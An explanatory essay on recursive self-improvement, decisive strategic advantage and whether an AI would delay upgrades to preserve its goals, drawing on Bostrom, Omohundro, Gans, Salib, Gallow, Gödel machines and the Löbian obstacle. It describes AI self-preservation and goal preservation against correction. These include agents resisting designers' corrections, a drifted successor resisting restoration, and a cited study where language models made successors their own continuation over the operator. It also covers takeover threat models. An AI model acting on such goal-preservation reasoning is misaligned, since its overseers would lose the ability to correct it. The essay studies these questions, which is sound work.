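# Decisive strategic advantage and restraint in AI self-improvement

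## What is the argument that a secure lead makes caution affordable?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system makes itself more capable, or builds a more capable system, and the result does the same again. The statistician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965. Greater ability helps with almost any goal, so most forecasts of AI risk since then have assumed that a system able to improve itself would do so as far as it could. An upgrade also carries risks for the system that makes it, because the new version may pursue different goals or work worse. An agent that cares about its goals therefore has a reason to test each change first, but it may not have time to do so if rivals are close behind.

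Writers on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) have long discussed whether one agent might get so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter. It seems such an agent could take as long as it liked over its next upgrade. The agent they discuss is usually an AI, but much of the reasoning also applies to a company, state or coalition that builds AI.

### Upgrades, leads and singletons

An upgrade is any change by which an agent becomes more capable or builds a more capable successor. This is broader than the usual notion of self-improvement, which *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) takes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and which covers only AI systems redesigning themselves to make better use of their resources. Upgrades include both an AI rewriting its own code and an AI training a separate, stronger model. Something close to this already happens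 under human direction. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, so one generation of models helps to build the next.

The successor is whatever system exists after the upgrade, either the old one with changes or a new one running beside it. Goal preservation means ensuring that the successor pursues the present agent's goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives an example of how this can fail. An AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful system and sends it to collect the world's steel. The steel collector starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on, and when the maker tries to disable it, it destroys the maker.

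"Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, from *Superintelligence* (2014), for a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is a common but doubtful example. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, which KatjaGrace (2014) opened with *Superintelligence 7*, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled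 it.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one effective decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine strong enough that nobody could thwart its plans. A world government on Earth would not count if there were independent space colonies within reach. A decisive lead is one route to a singleton, because the leader could use its technology to stop others from catching up. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a leader, which grows out of a moral code that everybody comes to adopt.

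Caution requires a secure lead, one that no rival can overturn while the leader takes the time it wants to be careful. An AI that is safely two years ahead and needs six months to test its next upgrade has a secure lead for that purpose, even if it could never dominate the world. But a decisive strategic advantage can lapse. Bostrom's definition requires only that the holder *could* achieve domination, and if it leaves its rivals alone and waits, they may catch up. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale infers that an actor willing to use such an advantage would want to use the first one that works.

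Some later definitions of decisive strategic advantage include permanence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. An agent that met these definitions would have a secure lead for as long as it chose, but under Bostrom's wording it may first have to deal with its rivals.

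### Why an agent would want to be smarter

Greater intelligence seems useful for almost any final goal, other things being equal. An AI that wants to make paper clips and one that wants to compute digits of pi would both do better if they reasoned well, because better reasoners pick better means. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, builds on Omohundro and calls this instrumental convergence. He argues that some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes intelligence, self-preservation, better technology and resources. He allows exceptions, such as an agent with access to reliable expert advice, which may have little need for more intelligence. The step from "useful" to "likely to be pursued" is also weaker than it looks. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental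 convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

Other things are often not equal, because Bostrom's list also includes goal preservation. An agent will do more for its present goals in the future if it keeps them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the example of an agent that switches from wanting as many paper clips as possible to wanting as few as possible, which would probably lead to fewer paper clips. The goal that gives an agent a reason to become smarter therefore also gives it a reason to avoid doing so in ways that might change that goal, which is why Omohundro expected self-improving systems to modify themselves carefully.

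### Two remarks by Bostrom

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom describes a special case in which an agent is in a position to become the first superintelligence and has fairly unbounded final goals, so that it always has a use for more resources. Greater intelligence might give this agent a decisive advantage, and with it the power to shape the future of Earth-originating life according to its preferences. Bostrom writes that such an agent would place "a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement".

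Tarsney's formal work lends this some support. He models agents that maximize expected utility but whose goals are unknown to an observer, and shows that no complete ranking of situations by power will predict their choices, because too much depends on their goals. However, no such agent could expect to do better than it would with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might still not seek such power if it had to sacrifice too much to get it or had good prospects without it. But an agent one upgrade away from dominating the world is close to the case where instrumental convergence is most predictive.

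The other remark is in a footnote about technology in general. Bostrom lists reasons why a singleton might decline to develop some technology, then adds that some current reasons for developing technology, such as those created by unwanted arms races, would not apply to a singleton. He does not apply this to cognitive enhancement, but the reasoning extends easily, since an upgrade is a technology. The agent with the strongest reason to upgrade is the one about to overtake everybody, and once it has done so and shut out its rivals, it loses one of its main reasons to hurry.

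An agent can place enormous value on becoming more intelligent and still care very little whether it happens this year or in fifty years. Bostrom leaves open whether an agent that gained a decisive strategic advantage would then slow down, and whether it could have gained that advantage without the hasty upgrades it could now avoid.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that these remarks suggest runs as follows.

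1. Upgrades are risky. Before any upgrade the agent sees some probability that it will damage the agent's goals or competence beyond repair. This is the upgrade risk.
2. Time spent on verification (proof, testing or inspection before the upgrade) lowers that risk.
3. Rivals make that time costly, because one of them may take the lead for good while the agent waits.
4. A secure lead removes this cost.

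The holder of a secure lead can therefore rationally practise restraint, which means delaying, limiting or refusing an upgrade while the risk is still too high.

As an invented example, suppose an agent puts the risk of a ruined upgrade at 10 percent today and 2 percent after a year of verification. Suppose also that a successful upgrade would settle the contest in its favour, and that a rival's victory would be as bad for it as a ruined upgrade. If the agent upgrades now, it succeeds with probability 0.90. If it waits and has no rivals, it succeeds with probability 0.98. If a rival has a 20 percent chance of getting permanently ahead during the year, waiting succeeds with probability 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.78, so upgrading now is better. If the rival's chance is 5 percent, waiting succeeds with probability of about 0.93, so waiting is better. The two options are equally good when the rival's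 chance is 1 − 0.90/0.98, or a little over 8 percent.

In this calculation, the agent only compares its chances of success, so risk aversion plays no part. Even an AI that would stake everything on a slightly favourable coin toss would wait if waiting had no downside.

Some of the argument's premises are weaker than others. Salib defends the claim that upgrades are risky by arguing that improved AIs threaten their originals in the same way that smarter-than-human AIs threaten humans. He grants that some AIs might solve the problem of aligning a successor, and those AIs would have little reason to wait. People who work on AI safety rarely question the premise that time helps. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats it as basic that safety progress needs time, even if AIs do most of the research. He has human developers in mind, and an AI checking its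 own successor may be better or worse placed. If no test would reveal the dangerous flaws, extra time for testing would not help. Salib also accepts that an arms race among rivals could produce self-improvement even if every individual AI would rather avoid it.

An agent with a secure lead loses nothing by waiting, almost by definition, so the harder question is whether anyone ever has such a lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt it. As long as well-resourced competitors can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, they can catch up without doing the work themselves. pimpale adds that if AI systems take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, several projects may be improving at once with no large gap between them. The leader also has to know that its lead is secure, because if it suspects a hidden rival, it still has a reason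 not to wait.

### Sufficient, necessary, or neither?

The four premises support the claim that a secure lead is sufficient for restraint, meaning that whoever has one can safely go slowly. They don't support the claim that a secure lead is necessary, meaning that nobody without one can safely go slowly, though the two are easy to confuse.

The claim that a secure lead is necessary looks false as it stands. The agent in the example above has a 5 percent chance of being overtaken, so its lead is not secure, but it should still wait. If upgrading is risky enough, an agent should wait even with a far weaker lead. Suppose the risk is 60 percent today and 5 percent after a year, and a rival has an even chance of getting ahead in the meantime. Waiting is still better, because it gives a 0.50 × 0.95, or about 0.48, chance of success, while upgrading now gives 0.40. And an agent that values a rival's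 success nearly as much as its own loses little by being overtaken.

Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" to mean spending one's margin over competitors on extra safety work without falling behind, which is possible only as long as the margin lasts. "Dropping out of the race" means slowing down even though one will fall behind, for instance because the risks of pressing on are too high. He also gives a case in which two competitors might both hold back although neither is ahead. Suppose a country estimates the risk of human extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and an eventual 10 percent if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, the country has a reason to rush as well. If the competitor is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and a better position for the survivors may not be worth that. Salib expects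 AIs to be better than humans at cooperating to resist upgrades that none of them wants. In all these cases, the decision depends on how likely and how bad it is to be overtaken, compared with the danger of the upgrade. A secure lead can favour waiting because it makes being overtaken less likely.

A secure lead makes caution safer but doesn't guarantee that the leader will choose it, because it removes only the danger from rivals, and delay can have other disadvantages. The forum post *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* reproduces the abstract of a newer working paper in which Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He takes the standpoint of people already alive, who could gain much longer lives from it, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, a result that doesn't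 depend on the presence of rivals. An AI does not age, but one with unbounded goals also loses something by waiting, because the expansion of the universe carries distant regions permanently out of its reach.

Whether a lead becomes secure also depends on what the leader is willing to do. Some American officers argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union while the nuclear monopoly lasted, and President Eisenhower, as pimpale recounts, balked at the expected number of dead. Pimpale therefore counts political will as part of a decisive strategic advantage. For questions about restraint, it is better to treat will and advantage separately, because a state that could shut out its rivals but refuses to do so still has rivals and still loses something by waiting. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many of the factors that keep humans from turning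 such an advantage into a singleton would not apply to an AI. An AI without those inhibitions would be more likely to get the time that caution needs. Whether it would use that time for verification depends on its goals and on how much it expects to learn from the tests.

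## Why would an AI hesitate to upgrade itself?

The argument for restraint depends on upgrades being risky. If the danger were negligible, an AI would have nothing to verify, and the size of its lead would not affect how fast it upgraded itself.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, contains the classic statement of the danger. An AI that changes its own software or hardware changes everything it will do afterwards. Making its algorithms more efficient improves its performance forever, but if the same change subtly alters its goals, it may behave badly forever by its present standards. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them through a mutation or a malicious suggestion. He expected AIs to be careful, starting by studying how they themselves work. They would also spell out any goals that their designers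 had left implicit in an algorithm, because later versions will modify themselves too and will need to know what to preserve.

Omohundro did not expect AIs to refrain from improving themselves, and he thought it hopeless to try to stop them. An AI locked out of its own code would treat the lock as a problem to solve, and one with a built-in revulsion to changing itself could build other agents to do the new computations for it. The AI he describes would therefore still upgrade itself, but carefully. He doesn't estimate how long it would deliberate first, and rivals would hardly matter if it took only an afternoon.

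### When an agent leaves its goals alone

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and the policy that will control it from the next step on. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. The agent can choose almost any policy. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less than earlier ones.

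How the agent uses this freedom depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future by the utility function it will have then, so it does best by installing one that always returns the maximum. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that exploits a bug in its text interface to set its own utility permanently to 1, after which it has no reason to play chess. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if it would always follow its current policy. It therefore sees no difference between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, and may wreck itself by accident.

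A "realistic" agent also judges by its current utility function, but it predicts what the new policy would actually do. In slightly simplified notation, the value it assigns to an action is:

Q(h, a) = E[ u(h, a, e) + γ · V(h, a, e; π′) ]

Here h is the history so far, a is the action (including the choice of a new policy π′), and e is what the agent observes next. E is the average over the observations the agent considers possible. The agent's present utility function is u, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. V is the total utility from then on if π′ takes over, still measured by u.

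Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy will only switch to policies that act just as well by its original utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's original goals. If its designers gave it the wrong goals, it will resist their attempts to correct them.

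This result explains why an agent would refuse a change that it knows to be bad for its goals, but not why it would hesitate. The agent in the model knows what each new policy would do, so its upgrade risk is zero, whereas an agent hesitates when it cannot work out V.

As an invented example, suppose an agent is unsure whether its goals would survive an upgrade. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.5 per step, for a total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The upgrade takes effect at once and raises this to 1 per step, for a total of 10, if the agent's goals survive. If they don't, it earns nothing. Upgrading now beats never upgrading if the goals have more than a 50 percent chance of surviving. If the agent currently earns only 0.01 per step, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough. An AI that can make only a few paper clips now, but could turn galaxies into paper clips after upgrading,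 is in this position, so even a very high risk of losing its goals would not make it refuse forever.

Even when the stakes are so large that an AI shouldn't refuse an upgrade forever, it could still have good reason to delay. Suppose one step of testing would raise its chance of survival from 50 to 60 percent. Upgrading now is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, while waiting one step is worth 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.41.

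Some philosophers doubt that rational agents must preserve their goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that an agent is irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but not if it has already dropped that goal. Even if this is correct about what rationality requires, a realistic agent would still turn down a change to its goals, because it judges the change beforehand, by the goals it still has. But if the argument holds, an AI could be perfectly rational without caring about keeping its goals, so whether it hesitates would depend partly on how its designers built it.

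### Gans's jungle

The economist Joshua Gans gave the first formal argument that an AI might decline to become more powerful. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) starts with the human version of the problem, which is that people who switch on an AI stronger than themselves may lose everything to it. The final version appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026.

He models an economy without property rights, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein call a jungle. Every agent has a strength, and a stronger agent can take whatever it wants from a weaker one without losing anything. Agents can't form coalitions. Humans have strengths from 0 to 1, and each holds some resources. The AI wants paper clips and starts with no resources and a strength of 0.

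Suppose first that the AI can gain strength just by spending resources. It will keep going to maximum strength if each increase brings in more resources than it uses. For example, let humans hold 1 unit of resources in total, spread evenly over strengths from 0 to 1, and let reaching strength s use s²/4 units. Each increase then brings in at least twice what it uses, so the AI climbs to strength 1, takes everything humans have, uses 0.25 units on the climb, and turns the remaining 0.75 into paper clips.

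Gans then adds two assumptions that block the climb. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, and gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power. He defends this by analogy with the division of labour, since a specialist will do the job faster and better than a paper-clip maker would. But the paper-clip AI now has to switch on a successor with goals of its own. In Gans's definition, an agent that switches on an AI has a control problem if three things are true:

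- The agent and the new AI have different interests.
- The new AI wants more resources than the agent, and everybody no stronger than the agent, hold together.
- The new AI is stronger than the agent.

An AI can also have a control problem, because the definition doesn't require the agent to be human. If a paper-clip AI switched on a power-seeking successor, the successor would take its resources and use them to gain more power instead of making paper clips. The paper-clip AI can make at least some paper clips if it leaves the successor off, so it does. It will switch on research AIs, which find better ways to make paper clips but can't seize anything. The research AIs won't build a power-seeker either, for the same reason. The paper-clip AI ends up getting its resources through voluntary trade, which leaves humans no worse off.

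One objection is that the paper-clip AI should give its successor the goal of collecting resources for paper clips and handing them over. Gans replies that the successor could never be certain its job was done. If it switched itself off, it could not come back, so it would keep gathering power in case somebody still needed it, and would use up resources its maker wanted. This reply seems too weak to support the model, in which the paper-clip AI declines because it would get no paper clips. A successor that hoards some of its takings can still deliver far more paper clips than its maker could produce alone.

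Another objection is that an AI could perhaps become more powerful itself while keeping its original goals, without any separate specialist. Gans writes that his paper cannot settle whether this is possible. If it is, the AI would go back to increasing its own power.

Salib questions Gans's assumptions that the AI would rely on specialised offspring and that it could not align them. It also looks doubtful that research can be kept separate from power, since an AI clever enough to invent new ways of turning wood into paper clips might also be clever enough to invent weapons. If a paper-clip AI saw this, it would have to fear its research AIs as well; otherwise, it would switch on a dangerous successor by mistake.

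### Salib's symmetry argument

Salib tries to make the argument without these assumptions. The usual case for fearing advanced AI is that a capable system can have any goals, that most goals give it reasons to seek resources and protect itself, and that alignment (giving it the intended goals) is hard. He argues that these points apply equally when an AI builds the system.

Aligning a successor would be hard for an AI, even though it seems to have an advantage over humans. Programmers wrote its objective function, the rule that scores its behaviour during training, and the AI could copy that function into its successor. But Salib argues that the copy may create a competitor. If the function gives an AI credit only for paper clips that it makes itself, the successor will compete for the steel to make its own paper clips, and it will be better at getting it.

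The AI could avoid this by sharing one objective function with its successor, so that both get credit for the same paper clips. Salib thinks this would also fail, because the AI may not care about its objective function. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an AI learns to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training. Natural selection favored human ancestors who left more descendants, yet people value food and sex for their own sake, and they didn't stop when they learned about genetics. Similarly, an AI that earned its reward by bending metal into paper clips might come to value the bending. Its successor, trained on the same function, might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The original AI would regard that as a disaster, even though the successor would make more paper clips.

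Goal misgeneralization happens in practice. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were worthless. Salib expects misgeneralization to be the normal result of training, partly because many other goals earn the same reward as the intended one, and partly because an agent can plan around a concrete goal like food much more easily than around an abstract one like genetic fitness.

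An AI would have to identify its real goals before it could pass them on, and in a system trained by current methods, those goals are spread across billions of numbers. Interpretability research tries to solve this problem, which is also one of the main obstacles for humans trying to align AI. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is roughly as hard for an AI as aligning an AI is for us.

The argument works best for AIs trained the way they are today. An AI whose behaviour is controlled by a simple, explicitly written goal, like the agents modelled by Everitt and colleagues, could easily pass that goal to a successor of the same design. Salib grants that scattered goals are a feature of current machine learning and need not be a feature of every possible AI. If Omohundro is right that AIs will want to write their goals out clearly, more of them may eventually have goals that are easy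 to pass on. But for an AI with scattered goals, writing them out and handing control to the written version is itself a dangerous upgrade, because any mistake in the written version becomes part of its goals.

### Copies, hardware and backups

Some upgrades don't involve training. An AI could run millions of exact copies of itself, or it could move to faster computers. Either would make it far more capable without changing the numbers that encode its goals.

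Salib argues that copying itself or getting better hardware could still be risky for an AI. Copies may have identical goals that refer to different individuals. Training usually has to reward an AI for what it does itself, since it would learn little from rewards for paper clips that others made. An AI may therefore want to maximise the number of paper clips that *it* makes, and a copy with the same goal would be a competitor. Large groups, such as governments and corporations, also drift away from what their members want. Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively low-risk upgrade, but getting it may take complicated physical work, perhaps even building a semiconductor factory, which humans might notice and stop. Running faster can also change an AI's priorities. A simulated human brain that ran thousands of times faster than ours would face very different opportunity costs and find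 the physical world maddeningly slow, so it might not go on wanting the same things.

These replies show that the upgrades carry some risk, but not that the risk is large. A processor twice as fast seems unlikely to make an AI stop wanting paper clips. An AI worried about its copies could give them short tasks, delete them afterwards, and forbid them to copy themselves. It might well refuse to retrain itself but still rent every computer it can afford, then use the extra capacity to study the riskier upgrades. So an AI would probably hesitate over only some upgrades, and one that avoids those that might change its goals may keep growing in power for a long time.

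Backups offer limited protection against goal drift. An AI might plan to upgrade in small steps and restore the old version if its goals begin to change. But a successor whose goals have drifted judges the plan by its new goals, so it has the same reason to resist restoration that a realistic agent has to resist any change of goals. The plan works only if somebody else can enforce it against a more capable system.

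### Which ability comes first?

Salib argues that an AI would hesitate only if it can improve itself, recognises the risk, and cannot yet align what it would build. He therefore asks in which order the abilities to improve itself, recognise the risk, and align a successor will emerge. The six possible orders are shown here with his first estimate of the danger to humans.

| Order of emergence | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
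|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses to solve alignment | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves to the limit without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves to the limit as soon as it can | High |
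| Align, improve, recognise | Improves to the limit as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AI to gain easier abilities before harder ones, and he ranks recognising the risk of self-improvement as the easiest. To improve itself on purpose, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue goals in unexpected ways. That knowledge is most of what it needs to see the danger, while improving itself also takes advanced machine learning skills. Alignment comes last because only a few of the many ways to build a more capable system produce an aligned one. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, very few can advance the state of the art, and nobody had solved alignment when Salib wrote in 2024.

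This ranking makes "recognise, improve, align" the most likely order, so Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. At that point they would understand why a successor might be dangerous to them but couldn't yet align one. Humans would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first, though they could waste it by pushing AI beyond the human level themselves.

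He also argues that the orders in which alignment comes early are less alarming than they look, because they would be likely only if alignment were easy, and then humans would probably solve it soon. This may reassure humans, but it gives an AI no reason to hesitate.

The ranking may be wrong to assume that an AI that understands a risk will act on it. Salib points out that GPT-4 could explain why AIs should fear improved AIs, but a system can give this explanation when asked and never consider it when setting up a training run. Humans understand the danger and keep building AI, which Salib attributes largely to arms races, though overconfidence could also explain it. An AI that is wrongly certain it has solved alignment will be as willing to upgrade itself as one that has solved it.

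A narrow system might also become excellent at machine learning research without any notion of its own goals. Salib regards this as a serious danger but doesn't count it as self-improvement, since humans would be using the system as a tool. This exclusion is fair because his argument concerns agents that weigh their options, but it means that AI could keep improving quickly even if every AI with goals would prefer to stop.

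### Restraint without a lead

The hesitant AI has no lead in either Gans's or Salib's argument. Gans's paper-clip AI is the weakest agent in the jungle, and it declines to become stronger. Salib's AI is about as capable as an average person. If either argument works, it is a further reason to think restraint doesn't require a secure lead.

How much a rival can push an AI to upgrade depends on the upgrade risk. In Gans's model the successor is certain to leave its maker with nothing, which amounts to an upgrade risk of 1. No rival can make such an upgrade attractive, because the worst a rival can do is also to leave the AI with nothing. But at a risk of 0.9, an AI that a rival will certainly destroy unless it upgrades is better off upgrading, since that gives it a 10 percent chance of success. Gans's jungle contains no rival AI that might upgrade first, and the humans in it don't grow stronger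 while the paper-clip AI holds off.

Salib also doesn't consider rivals in his case for individual hesitation, since he deals with arms races separately. The two arguments show that an agent without a lead can rationally hold back when the upgrade is hopeless, or when nobody is about to overtake it. They don't settle whether it should hold back when an upgrade would probably fail but might succeed, and a rival is close behind.

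### Is more intelligence worth wanting?

Gans and Salib weigh the danger of an upgrade against its appeal, which they mostly take for granted. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions that appeal in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown, and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. We don't expect Sia to like any one outcome more than another, and we can't infer how she feels about some outcomes from how she feels about others. Gallow then asks what she is likely to choose, given only that she is rational.

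Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. When there are three or more, and her desires follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to prefer acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act to Sia is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An act with one certain outcome is worth as much as that outcome, which she may love or hate. If an act has four equally likely outcomes, her likes and dislikes partly cancel, and its value is typically only half as far from the middle of the range. Predictable acts are therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the chances that Sia will choose them are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

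Gallow finds that Sia also leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will later choose between outcomes A and B, and will choose A if she changes her desires now. Judged by her present desires, keeping them is better if she prefers B and no worse otherwise. There are exceptions. In one that Gallow constructs, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons, again and again. Each press makes her want only to press the right button, and pressing that one restores her original desire, so she best satisfies that desire by letting it change.

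Gallow finds no such tendency towards cognitive enhancement. If anything, becoming smarter "seems to leave more to chance", because Sia cannot know what she will choose once her thinking has changed. Some goals also give her no reason to enhance herself. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, enhancing her mind first would delay the delivery.

This supports the idea that rational agents are generally more attached to their goals than to becoming smarter. But Gallow's remark about enhancement comes from a discussion of one-off decisions, in which the probability of each outcome doesn't depend on what Sia wants. A smarter Sia who kept her desires would steer towards outcomes she likes, so many desires would make the upgrade attractive. Gallow also finds that Sia leans towards acts that give her more choices later, which some upgrades would do. And AI companies don't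 choose their systems' goals at random. An AI trained to carry out large, open-ended projects will have more use for intelligence than Sia does on average. The finding applies most strongly when an AI can't tell whether its goals would survive, which Salib expects to be the normal case.

### What present AI systems do

There is little evidence on how existing AI systems treat their successors, although today's models already help to build the next ones. No plateau of the kind Salib predicted has appeared. This hardly tests his prediction, which applies only if AIs have a say in whether to build the next model, because people still make that decision.

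*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) asked five open-weight language models what they would do with a successor. In one scenario, a model has developed a far more capable successor on its operator's instructions and will be retired once the successor is in use. The model can train the successor as its own continuation, make the successor obey the old model over the operator, or have the successor follow the operator. The models chose to have the successor follow the operator in 96 percent of answers and to train it as their own continuation in 4 percent.

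The researchers then fine-tuned versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Different versions learned that "I" meant their weights, running process, model family, goal or preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences now made the successor their continuation in 43 to 48 percent of answers, and the operator's share fell to between 41 and 46 percent. When they could adjust the successor's training data, every version usually increased the proportion that taught its own idea of itself.

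Another scenario comes closer to goal preservation. The model is the last holder of its preferences, with no backup, and must decide whether its successor will keep them. Even without the extra training, the models chose a successor with their own preferences in 98 percent of answers. The same models had almost always let the operator choose the successor when that was an option, so their choice seems to depend heavily on which options the researchers provide.

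These scenarios measure what a model would pass on to its successor. They don't directly measure whether it would hesitate, because none of them let it refuse to build the successor or ask for more time. Hao and Ho also note that all the choices were hypothetical, with no tools or real consequences, and that they trained each version only once. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do in charge of a training run.

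The results, including the models' willingness to help build the next model, are also weak evidence about the agents that Omohundro and Salib describe, because those agents have stable goals. A few hours' worth of dialogue about the word "I" moved these models from almost always deferring to the operator to doing so less than half the time. Training a model to identify with its goal made it only 8 percentage points more likely to reject a new one. A system whose attitude to its successor shifts so easily may have few lasting goals to protect.

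## Can extra time make an upgrade safer?

An AI trying to preserve its goals benefits from delaying an upgrade only if the delay lowers the upgrade's risk to those goals. If the risk would be 10 percent both today and after a century of checking, a hundred-year lead would not make the upgrade safer. The case for restraint therefore depends on how much the AI can learn through verification, and how quickly. The AI can try to prove that its successor will be safe, or it can run tests.

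### Proof before change

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program deals with the outside world while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, the rewards it can earn, the costs of computing, and whatever its designers know about the environment. The searcher tries out pairs, each made of a possible rewrite and a proof about it, until it has proved a statement of this form:

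expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is

The machine rewrites itself once it has proved that doing so is better than leaving its code as it is. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search, which might find something better later, so the proof also shows that further searching isn't worth the delay. If the machine's axioms described rivals, the danger that one of them gets ahead would also count against searching further.

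Requiring a machine to prove that a rewrite is useful before making it is about as careful as self-modification can be, but the proofs depend on the axioms being true. A machine with false beliefs about its environment could prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful. The machine also needs its utility function written in symbols before it can prove anything about that function. Salib expects AIs whose goals are scattered across billions of numbers, and an AI like that has no utility function it can write in symbols.

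Even with perfect axioms, a Gödel machine would have to ignore some good rewrites however long it searched. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to handle arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. With limited computing power, the machine would also miss rewrites whose proofs are too long to find, and extra time would help only with these. Schmidhuber is not worried, because he thinks humans cannot do much without a proof either. That seems too quick, since people adopt new medicines and bridge designs on evidence that falls far short of proof, and most of these changes turn out well.

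### The Löbian obstacle

Relying on proof raises a deeper problem when the successor will also act on proofs. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes an agent that builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The first agent has to trust the whole series. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described why an agent that relies on proof has trouble establishing that trust.

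The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one. If it could work out in advance everything a smarter system would do, that system would not be smarter. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call reasoning about such a system "Vingean reflection", in a paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced. The agent needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will be safe. The obvious one goes like this:

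1. The agent accepts only what it can prove in some formal system, T.
2. It builds a successor that follows the same rule and does nothing until it has proved in T that the action is safe.
3. The agent can therefore prove that if the successor takes an action, T contains a proof that the action is safe.
4. To conclude that the action *is* safe, the agent needs one more statement: if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe.

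Löb's theorem (1955) blocks the last step, even though the agent already relies on T for everything else. For any claim S, a system like T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T can already prove S. The agent can therefore trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if the agent could have proved this itself.

The reason is related to the liar paradox. Gödel found a way to write sentences that refer to themselves, so we can write a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S is true". Suppose T can prove that if it proves S, then S is true.

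1. If T proved L, it could also prove that it had done so, because T can check its own proofs. Putting the two together, it would prove S.
2. We assumed that if T proves S, then S is true. So if T proves L, S is true.
3. But that is exactly what L means, so T has just proved L.
4. By the first step, T proves S.

Nothing here depends on what S is. If T could vouch for its proofs of every claim, it could prove that 1 equals 2.

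Several weaker forms of trust avoid the theorem, but each has a drawback. The simplest uses a ladder of systems, each strong enough to prove that the next one down is reliable. An agent on rung 100 can trust a successor on rung 99, which can trust one on rung 98. But each generation can prove less than its maker, and the ladder ends after a hundred upgrades. That would be enough for an AI that expects to upgrade itself ten times. One that expects millions of upgrades would have to start very high on the ladder, with assumptions that are harder to be sure of.

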